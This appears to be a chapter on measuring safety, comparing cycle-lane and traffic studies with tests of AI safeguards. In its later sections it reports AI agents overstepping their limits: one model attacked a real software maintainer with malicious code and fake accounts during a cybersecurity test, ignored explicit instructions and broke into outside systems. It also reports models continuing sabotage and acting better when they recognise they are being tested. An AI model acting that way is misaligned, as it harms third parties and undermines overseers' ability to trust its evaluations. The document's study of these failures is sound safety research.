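The 98% reduction depends heavily on adjustments to the raw crash counts. Between 2017 and 2020, Seattle recorded 90 bicycle crashes on no more than 180 stretches with separated lanes, or at least one for every two stretches. Streets without lanes had 323 crashes on more than 4,000 stretches, or about one for every 13. Across the cities with data, separated lanes averaged 135 cyclists a day, compared with 9 on streets without lanes. Dividing crashes per stretch by these averages turns an apparent sixfold increase into a reduction of at most 58%. The rest of the 98% reduction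 would have to come from the matching and the statistical model.

Most of the cyclist numbers were estimates from a model that used lane type as an input. Under this model, a street with a separated lane has about 14 times as many cyclists as an otherwise identical street with none. The researchers then used those estimates to separate the effect of the lane from the effect of the number of cyclists. A regression can barely separate the effects of two inputs that are so closely related, which may be why the standard errors are so large.

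Other results in the chapter are more precise. Compared with matched streets, streets with ordinary painted lanes had 68% fewer crashes in Philadelphia, 38% fewer in Austin and Dallas-Fort Worth, and 5% fewer in Minneapolis. The chapter's discussion also describes a reduction of about two thirds in Seattle as statistically significant, but the p-value in its results is 0.306.

### Where cyclists ride and where they crash

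Researchers can allow for exposure without counting cyclists on every street by using a case-control study, which compares places where a crash happened with a sample of places where one could have happened. In *Cycling injury risk in London*, Aldred, Goodman and colleagues (2018) compared 6,244 places where cyclists had been injured with 6,046 control points. They chose the control points at random in proportion to the amount of cycling on each street, as estimated by Transport for London's model of cycle traffic. If every street were equally safe, the two sets of points would have the same distribution.

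They did not. Roads with a 20 mph limit had 1,174 injury points and 1,721 control points, and those with a 30 mph limit had 4,966 and 4,208:

odds ratio = (1,174 ÷ 4,966) ÷ (1,721 ÷ 4,208) = 0.24 ÷ 0.41 = 0.58

Because the control points follow the amount of cycling, this odds ratio can be read much like a rate ratio. It suggests that the risk on 20 mph roads was 42% lower, but these roads also tend to be quieter. After adjusting for road type, junctions, traffic and other factors, the researchers estimated a 21% reduction in the odds.

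In the adjusted model, roads with limits of 40 mph or more looked safer than 20 mph roads. The researchers found this hard to believe and suggested that cyclists on the faster roads might be more skilled or riding on the pavement. Such differences between cyclists could also distort the comparison of 20 and 30 mph roads.

A case-crossover study controls for differences between cyclists by comparing each person with themselves. In their later study of British commuters, Aldred and colleagues modelled the route from each cyclist's home to the crash and picked a random point along it as a control. The cyclist's age, caution and bicycle are the same at the crash site and the control point. Only pairs in which the two points differ are informative. If 300 cyclists crashed beside a painted lane but had a control point without one, and 200 had the reverse, the odds ratio would be 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5.

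With 3,341 pairs and adjustment for other road features, the odds ratio was 1.54 (1.24 to 1.91) for painted lanes and 2.98 (2.25 to 3.95) for ordinary roundabouts. The roundabout result supports the Belgian and Danish findings in the Cochrane review. The adjusted results showed no clear difference between 20 and 30 mph roads, in contrast to the London result.

A 54% increase in the odds of injury is hard to reconcile with 68% fewer crashes in Philadelphia. The British lanes may have been bad, as the researchers believe. They cite London research in which protected tracks reduced the risk by 40% to 65% while painted advisory lanes increased it by 30%. But their result also depends on the modelled routes. If cyclists go out of their way to use lanes, the control points will include too few lanes, and lanes will look more dangerous than they are. The researchers also could not tell whether cyclists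 were in the lane when they crashed.

Even so, these two studies account for exposure better than the Seattle comparison does. Their control points represent where people probably cycled, and neither had to estimate both the effect of a lane and the number of cyclists from almost the same information.

### A release date as an interruption

AI developers can date a change far more precisely than a highway authority can. Their logs record the minute a new filter started, and the filter applies to every conversation from then on, whereas drivers may take weeks to get used to a new speed limit.

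The series is usually short for AI systems. Wales had decades of collision records before it changed the speed limit, but a company that replaces its model every four months has only four monthly counts before a change and four after it. The regression has to estimate four coefficients from these eight points. Weekly counts would give about 17 points on each side, but they would contain the same harmful events, so the estimate would hardly become more precise.

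Rapid growth in use is easier to account for, as long as the company publishes the number of conversations. Researchers can then track harms per conversation instead of the total. But new users may be less likely to come to harm than early users, in which case the rate would have fallen even without a new filter.

A second outcome that the safety measure should not affect can take the place of a control group. The chatbot company from the earlier example could track complaints about its replies to distressed users alongside complaints about wrong tax advice. Its new reply to distressed users should affect only the first kind. If both kinds fall in the same week, a new complaint form or a change in the users is a more likely explanation. Researchers should choose the second outcome in advance, since some series will fall in any given week by chance.

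The case-control design suits AI companies even better, because they can draw control conversations directly from their logs while London had to model where people cycled. Suppose that half of the distressed users get the new reply during a staged release, and the company learns of 200 suicide attempts from families, hospitals and lawsuits. In 80 cases the user had been getting the new reply, compared with 100 of 200 distressed users picked at random from the same weeks:

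odds ratio = (80 ÷ 120) ÷ (100 ÷ 100) = 0.67

The interval runs from 0.45 to 0.99. The company can miss some attempts, provided it is equally likely to hear about an attempt under either reply and the two groups are otherwise alike.

A case-crossover study would compare a user's last conversation before an attempt with one from a month earlier. This removes differences in age or long-standing illness, but not the effect of a crisis that began in between. If everyone switched to the new reply during that month, only the later conversation would have it, so the new reply would seem to cause the attempts even if it didn't. The design is better suited to safeguards that switch on and off, such as a filter that occasionally fails.

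### What incident databases count

Outside researchers don't have these logs, so they often use public lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. The OECD runs a similar monitor that searches news articles automatically. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023.

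An event enters such a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a journalist who finds it interesting. Journalists may write hundreds of articles about a chatbot's part in a teenager's death and none about a thousand small frauds. A single entry can cover one wrongful arrest or a large number of fake images. The number of entries may rise because harm has increased or because more reporters are covering the subject.

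The databases also lack a denominator, such as the number of people using AI. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 100 million in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If overall AI use grew that fast, incidents per user roughly halved while total incidents rose by 56%. Nobody can tell whether AI became safer, because the share of harms reported in the press may also have changed. The databases are good for finding kinds of harm that developers had not considered, but they are nearly useless for estimating whether a safeguard reduced those harms.

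New laws will add reports that do not depend on newspapers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. A legal definition of an incident makes the reports more comparable from year to year, and California will publish anonymised summaries.

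But California's definition is narrow. It covers events such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most harm that chatbots do to individual users would not count. With luck the annual total will be close to zero, which is too low to calculate a useful rate ratio.

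The states could make the reports more informative by also requiring monthly usage figures for each model, which neither law does. Researchers will have to be careful with the first years of data, because a duty to report raises the number of reports, just as the new system in Dyfed-Powys raised the number of serious injuries recorded.

### Waymo and the human driver

Waymo is a rare example of an AI company that measures exposure well. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how far those vehicles travel. Waymo voluntarily publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, so anyone can calculate their crash rate.

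*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in the same cities. The taxis' rate of crashes with a suspected serious injury or death was 85% lower, and their rate of crashes that injured cyclists was 82% lower. In Waymo's update to June 2025, which covered 96 million miles, the rate was 91% lower for crashes with a serious injury or death and 80% lower for crashes with any injury.

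The dispute is mainly about the human crash rate. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while human drivers often do not call the police. The federal regulator estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers multiply the human rate for crashes with any injury by 1.47 (1 ÷ 0.68). Without that correction, the 80% reduction would be about 71%. The correction is reasonable, since the taxis would otherwise look worse for reporting more, but a national estimate may not fit San Francisco or Phoenix.

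Critics also object that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, while Waymo's cars are new and well maintained. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment. Insurance claims also avoid the problem of missing police reports. However, Waymo employees did much of the work on both studies, and neither compares the taxis with sober, attentive drivers only.

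Like the Seattle study, this is a comparison at one point in time between groups that were not randomly assigned. It is far more convincing because the distance is known and the reduction remains large under every benchmark researchers have tried. A chatbot company could just as easily publish how many conversations it has, but it would still lack a human benchmark, because nobody knows how many suicide attempts follow a conversation with a friend or an evening using a search engine.

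## Laboratory tests, near misses and rare harms

Waymo's comparison with human drivers is informative because its taxis have driven tens of millions of miles. Most studies of cycle lanes and AI safeguards record far fewer harmful events. Researchers in both fields therefore often count a substitute outcome, something more common that is used in place of the harm, such as near misses on a street or bad answers in a test. A substitute is useful only if a change in it goes with a similar change in the harm.

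### How many streets or prompts a study needs

The National Academies researchers calculated how many street sections they would need to compare streets with and without bike lanes. They defined the crash rate as crashes divided by the volume of cyclists, and expected a baseline rate below 0.02. The table shows the number of sections needed at three baseline rates.

| Reduction in crashes | Baseline 1 | Baseline 0.1 | Baseline 0.02 | Baseline 0.02, extra variation |
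|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 167 | 834 | 1,667 |
| 40% | 49 | 488 | 2,440 | 4,880 |
| 20% | 243 | 2,422 | 12,106 | 24,212 |

The last column applies if crash counts vary more than chance alone predicts, as they usually do. If the baseline means crashes per section, multiplying it by the number of sections gives about 17 expected crashes for a 60% reduction and 242 for a 20% reduction, whatever the baseline.

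Even 12,106 sections seem too few to reliably detect a 20% reduction in crashes. If half of them had a cycle lane and the lanes cut crashes by that much, researchers would expect about 121 crashes on the sections without lanes and 97 on the others. The 95% interval around the ratio of 0.80 would run from 0.61 to 1.05, which includes no effect. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, they would need about 35,000 sections.

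AI developers have a similar problem with tests that find nothing. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the rule of three:

upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be 0.57%. At that rate, 100,000 similar requests a day would produce 570 harmful answers. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

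The bound is also too low if the prompts resemble one another. Test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt tends to refuse others from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the bound nearly doubles to 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

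### What a clean result is worth

A bound doesn't tell a developer how much to change its mind. Kaur approaches this by comparing two possibilities: that the failure rate is *p*, and that it is half of *p*. A clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

A factor of 1 means the test was uninformative. If the model fails on exactly one prompt, the factor is twice the same expression with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. For 520 prompts the factors are:

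| Higher rate, compared with half of it | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean result is strong evidence when the higher rate is 1%, because a model with that failure rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520. It is almost no evidence when the higher rate is 0.01%. Kaur calculates that a clean result carries more evidence than a single failure only if the higher rate is above 0.13%. When the higher rate is 1%, one failure in 520 also favours the lower rate, so it doesn't conflict with a clean result and developers have no reason to set it aside.

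Rarer harms take many more prompts to test. For a clean test to cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold, it needs 458 prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop enlarging their prompt sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

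A skilled tester can do better than a fixed list. Suppose an expert team would find a serious problem in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.1 ÷ 0.9). But the 90% has to be measured by giving the team models known to have the problem. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models and almost never report how often their tests detect them. The false alarm rate matters too. If the team also reported problems in 90% of acceptable models, finding nothing would not change the odds.

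### Near misses on the road

Traffic engineers have long studied near misses, which they call conflicts, so that they don't have to wait years for collisions. A conflict is a moment when two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. Observers, or software that analyses video, measure how close they came. A car that is 12 metres behind a cyclist and closing at 8 metres a second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Another measure is post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there.

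A busy junction may have dozens of conflicts a day, so researchers can compare the weeks before and after a change instead of the years. They also avoid the gaps in police records. But a fall in conflicts matters only if collisions fall too:

rate ratio for collisions = ratio of conflicts × ratio of collisions per conflict

Suppose a city paints a junction green and conflicts fall by half. If the paint makes cyclists so confident that they stop looking over their shoulders, each remaining conflict might be twice as likely to end in a collision. The ratio of collisions after painting to collisions before would then be 0.5 × 2, or 1, so the paint would not have reduced collisions.

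Researchers therefore have to validate the substitute. The easiest check is whether junctions with more conflicts also have more collisions, but this is weak evidence, since busy junctions will have more of both. A more convincing test takes several measures that have already changed the number of collisions and checks whether conflicts changed by about the same proportion. This requires good collision data, which researchers lacked in the first place. They can instead validate conflicts at a few busy junctions with long records and then use them at other junctions, as long as conflicts turn into collisions about equally often there. Kaur cites the same condition from medicine, where a substitute supports claims about a disease only if it predicts that disease in the population concerned.

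### From near misses to collisions

Researchers can estimate collisions from near misses alone using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a set. They record the smallest gap between road users each hour, fit a curve to these minimums, and extend it to a gap of zero, which is a collision.

In the simplest version, the hourly minimums follow a Gumbel distribution. When collisions are rare, the chance of one in any hour is approximately

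e^(−*m*/*s*)

where *m* is the most common value of the hourly minimum and *s* measures its spread. If *m* is 3 seconds and *s* is 0.3, the chance is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. If every hour of the year were alike, the junction would have 0.4 collisions a year.

The estimated collision rate is very sensitive to the spread, *s*. With 200 hours of video, researchers could estimate *s* only to within about 0.03. The junction would have 0.13 collisions a year if *s* were 0.27, and 0.99 if it were 0.33. This range ignores the error in *m* and assumes the Gumbel curve is correct.

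The method also assumes that collisions are near misses that came a little closer. This is plausible when a driver sees a cyclist and cuts in too tightly, but less so when the driver never sees the cyclist, which may be how many collisions at roundabouts happen. A camera could record months of comfortable gaps between drivers and the cyclists they noticed, but a curve fitted to those gaps would reveal little about the risk to cyclists that drivers didn't notice.

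### Forecasting rare answers from a model

The same mathematics works for chatbots. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it to predict failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer. This probability corresponds to the gap between road users. The researchers measure it for every query in a test, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. On that scale, the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

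Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be −2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 (about one in 180) and about −1.69 for the worst in 100,000 (about one in 49). A developer who had seen no harmful answers in the test would have good reason to expect some after release.

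Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts for requests about dangerous substances, using as few as 100 test queries to predict the worst among up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, and in 72% of cases across all the combinations they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Even with an error as large as tenfold, a forecast is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-hundred danger from a one-in-a-million one.

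Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model, so the same information in other words did not count. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained fairly accurate. The researchers never tested the method on anywhere near the billions of queries that popular chatbots receive.

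They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source. A developer can approximate this by testing with queries from past use, but people who want harmful answers change their requests when the old ones stop working. Traffic engineers have less reason to worry about this because few drivers deliberately try to get around a junction's safety features.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per query. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, first once each and then 10,000 times each.

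| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the models look almost equally safe after one try, but very different after 10,000. Some of the harmful answers may be mistakes by the automated judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. The judge's error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower than that, because the last figure in the table is only 17.9%, but it might have been higher on the other models' answers.

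Ten thousand tries per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They drew answers from a related model that gives harmful answers more often, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the related model, it counts as a hundredth of an answer. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, rewording a request in harmless-looking ways sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when thousands of people ask in their own words.

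### The same prompts with and without a safeguard

Most evidence on AI safety measures comes from experiments in which a developer sends the same requests to a model with and without a safeguard, then compares the number of harmful answers.

This is an excellent comparison in the laboratory. There are no users, so differences in users, season or amount of activity can't affect the result. Regression to the mean isn't a problem either if the developer uses new prompts instead of retesting prompts chosen because the model failed on them.

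Chance can still hide a real improvement. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is only 23%. Many published tests are therefore too small to show that a good safeguard works.

The bigger weakness is external validity, or how well a finding holds outside the study. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a scale where 1 means identical, the test prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another but less than 0.06 to the real messages. This shows that the tests don't resemble ordinary use, but they may resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

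Even a test with perfectly realistic prompts would count harmful answers rather than harm. The formula for conflicts applies here too, so the effect on harm is the ratio of harmful answers multiplied by the ratio of harm per harmful answer. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful answers may prevent very little harm if the blocked information is in any library, or if the people who most want it use another chatbot.

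Results from separate tests of safeguards are also hard to combine. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers layer safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose that a model's training fails to stop 5% of dangerous requests and a filter misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both. But if every request that gets past the training also gets past the filter, the figure is 5%. Only a test of the complete system can show which figure is closer.

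### OpenAI's replies to users in distress

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives figures for a change much like the one in the chatbot example. OpenAI updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model at the time, with help from more than 170 clinicians. It tested the update in three ways.

| Conversations about | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, automated scoring | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings | Fewer substandard replies in real use, estimated |
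|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% before, 92% after | 39% (677 replies) | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% before, 91% after | 52% (630 replies) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% before, 97% after | 42% (507 replies) | About 80% |

The automated tests used more than 1,000 conversations on each subject, so chance cannot explain the differences. For self-harm and suicide, the improvement of 14 percentage points would have a margin of error of only about 3 points. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

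OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, and used them both to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained to follow the guides should score well against them, even if they leave out something that matters to a suicidal person, so the score can't be used to detect such omissions.

The clinicians' ratings are a useful check because they rely on professional judgement. They show smaller improvements, although the comparison is with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, which is far from perfect given that two people who each rejected half of the replies at random would agree on 50%. Random disagreement usually makes two models look more alike than they are, so the real difference in quality could be larger than the measured one.

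The estimates from real use are the closest to what happened to users, but they come from a before-after comparison without a control group, and OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis lines and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The estimates also depend on how OpenAI detects the relevant conversations. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million users. If the detection system found all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, 40% of the people flagged would be false alarms. A small change in the detection system could then noticeably change the share of bad replies.

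Together, the three results make it very likely that the update brought ChatGPT's replies closer to what clinicians recommend, but none of them measures whether fewer people attempted suicide. A 65% drop in substandard replies would mean a 65% drop in attempts only if every attempt resulted from a substandard reply and all such replies were equally dangerous. Both assumptions are unlikely, because many people who attempt suicide would have done so whatever a chatbot wrote, and OpenAI's standard covers failures as different as not mentioning a helpline and encouraging a delusion.

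### A near miss in a cybersecurity test

AI developers sometimes have near misses in the ordinary sense. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI found no real-world harm.

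Nine in 43 is 21%, with an interval of about 11% to 35%. That rate doesn't apply to the public, who use models with the safeguards on. But the event is more informative than a bad answer to a test question, because it differed from an actual attack only in its outcome.

Near misses need a denominator just as collisions do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of the company's records for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The search found three in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where the company believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found a fourth in a set that the first search had missed, then scanned about 481 million transcripts of all kinds and found no more of similar severity. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first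 search, or one per 120 million if all four incidents are divided by the number of transcripts in the last scan. The first figure is much closer to a useful rate, because a model without internet access cannot break into outside systems.

UK AISI also investigated whether the behaviour in its own incident was a fluke, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the run in a simulation, stopped it just before the attack, and edited the model's summary of its work so far. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, or 12% (3% to 31%).

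This is a strong laboratory comparison because the researchers changed only one thing and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that an explicit instruction can stop most of these attacks in this situation, but not all of them.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models asked often attacked in situations where they said that an attack would. A questionnaire would therefore have been a very poor substitute for observing the models' behavior.

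### When a model recognises the test

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and ran eight models on them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to see why it did not try in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
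|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but that score is much less reassuring for GPT-5.5, which mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might succeed, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often.

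Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, which may reflect a successful change in their training, but they also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and the accompanying technical report therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment, meaning that a model reliably acts as its developers intend.

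A model may attack less often in tests only because it recognises more of them as tests. Suppose that two models would both attack in 60% of the runs they took to be real, and in none that they recognised as a test. If the first recognises the test in 2% of runs and the second in 98%, the first will attack in 59% of runs and the second in 1%. The difference would look like a success for safety training, although the two models would behave identically once released. Nobody knows that this happened with the Claude models, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

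When models can recognize a test, a clean result becomes less informative in the way Kaur describes. The expert team that finds a problem in 90% of unsafe models might find one in only 20% if those models behave well whenever they notice they are being tested. If 10% of acceptable models still look unsafe, finding nothing lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 1.1 (0.9 ÷ 0.8) instead of nine. Testing the team on a model known to be unsafe does not solve this if that model is worse at noticing tests than the one the team wants to assess.

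A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. The July incident strongly supports this, because Mythos 5 had described the maintainer, a real person, as part of the exercise.

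Researchers could look only at the runs in which a model does not mention that it might be in a test. That would help, but the chain of thought may leave out a suspicion that still affects what the model does. The remaining runs may also be unusual, since a model that stops early has less time to become suspicious. More realistic tests would give models less reason for suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues are working on such tests, but they had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often.

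Tests for sabotage have the same difficulty as those for cybersecurity. UK AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage and recorded whether they continued. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about these results too, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Drivers also slow down when they spot a speed camera, but engineers can hide a second camera further along the road to measure how fast they drive when they think nobody is watching.

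## Randomised trials and where they are feasible

Engineers could test whether speed cameras prevent crashes by randomly choosing which roads get one, but they hardly ever do. According to the National Academies, randomisation is "almost never possible in reality" when researchers evaluate road safety. AI developers have less reason not to randomise, because they can easily give a new filter or reply to a random subset of users.

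### Why cities don't draw lots

Cycle lanes are hard to assign at random. Councillors answer to residents, and a street often gets a lane because people there campaigned for it or because the road was due for resurfacing. Lanes also have to connect with each other, and a network chosen at random would be full of gaps. Building them is expensive too, and the evidence from a trial would mostly help cities other than the one that paid for it.

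The shortage of sites is harder to overcome than the politics. The National Academies researchers counted 170 separated lanes installed between 2017 and 2023 in Arlington, Boston, Minneapolis, Philadelphia and Seattle. Boston's 72 lanes had one recorded crash before installation and one afterwards. Even if all five cities had assigned lanes to streets at random, the trial would have been far too small.

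Randomising whole cities is harder still. If researchers randomly choose three cities out of six to receive a measure, there are only 20 possible choices. Even if the measure is useless, there is a 1 in 20 chance that they choose the three cities where collisions fall most, so the best possible ranking only just reaches a p-value of 0.05.

Even so, "almost never possible" describes what cities do now more than what they could do. A council that has approved 40 streets and can afford ten a year has to choose an order. It could treat the most dangerous streets first and draw lots for the rest. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the measure but the timing is random. London's 113 low-traffic neighbourhoods would have been enough for one.

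### Lights and yellow jackets

Researchers can randomise cyclists much more easily than streets. In a Danish trial published in 2018, Harry Lahrmann and colleagues gave bright yellow jackets to 3,402 volunteers and compared them with 3,391 who did not get one. Over a year, the rate of accidents with injuries was 47% lower among the cyclists given jackets.

The participants reported their own accidents, and they knew whether they had a jacket. The group with jackets also reported fewer accidents involving nobody else, which a visible jacket should not prevent, so some of them had probably left out minor falls. The researchers corrected for this and lowered their estimate to 38%. Randomisation had made the groups alike at the start but did not prevent this difference in reporting.

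An earlier Danish experiment, in Odense, compared 1,845 cyclists whose bicycles had lights that were always on with 2,000 who had none. The rate of injury accidents was 19% lower with the lights. These experiments are good evidence that making cyclists easier to see prevents injuries, at least among Danish volunteers. They did not test road layouts, so they cannot help a council choose between a painted lane and a kerb.

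### What AI developers could randomise

Most measures that act on one user at a time could be tested in a trial like the jacket trial, but those that act on a whole organisation need something closer to a trial that randomises streets.

| Measure | What chance would assign | Possible outcome | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reply to users in distress | User accounts | Suicide attempts | The company hears of few attempts |
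| Warning about medical advice | User accounts | Delays in seeing a doctor | Researchers have to follow users up |
| Reminder to take a break | User accounts | Sleep, hours of use | Users may switch to another chatbot |
| Tool that monitors AI agents | Companies | Successful staged attacks | Few companies may agree to take part |
| Staff training | Offices | Leaks of confidential data | Trained staff talk to colleagues |
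| Filter released in stages | Order of customer groups | Confirmed frauds | There may be only a few groups |

A company could also randomise individual conversations, which would give it a larger sample. But a user who sees a warning in one conversation may remember it in a later one that was assigned no warning. Assigning each user to one version for the whole trial avoids this problem.

In a trial of a monitoring tool, the number of recorded incidents is a misleading outcome. Companies with the tool will discover incidents that others miss, so they will record more even if the tool prevents some. Researchers could instead hire testers to try the same attacks on every company.

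Some measures cannot be tested in a trial. A legislature cannot apply a law to a random half of companies, although a regulator could choose at random which ones to inspect first. A developer that trains one frontier model has a sample of one. It can train many small models with and without a safety technique, but the largest model may respond differently. And if a measure is meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, there would almost certainly be no catastrophes in either arm of a trial.

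### Trials of AI help with dangerous tasks

The largest trials relevant to AI safety test whether a model helps people without expertise to do something dangerous. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 77 novices to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked unguided for eight weeks on laboratory tasks that imitate making a virus. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model for Amazon. They asked non-experts to write attack plans, which experts rated without knowing who had used the model.

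| Study | Participants | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three core laboratory tasks | 5.2%, compared with 6.6% without |
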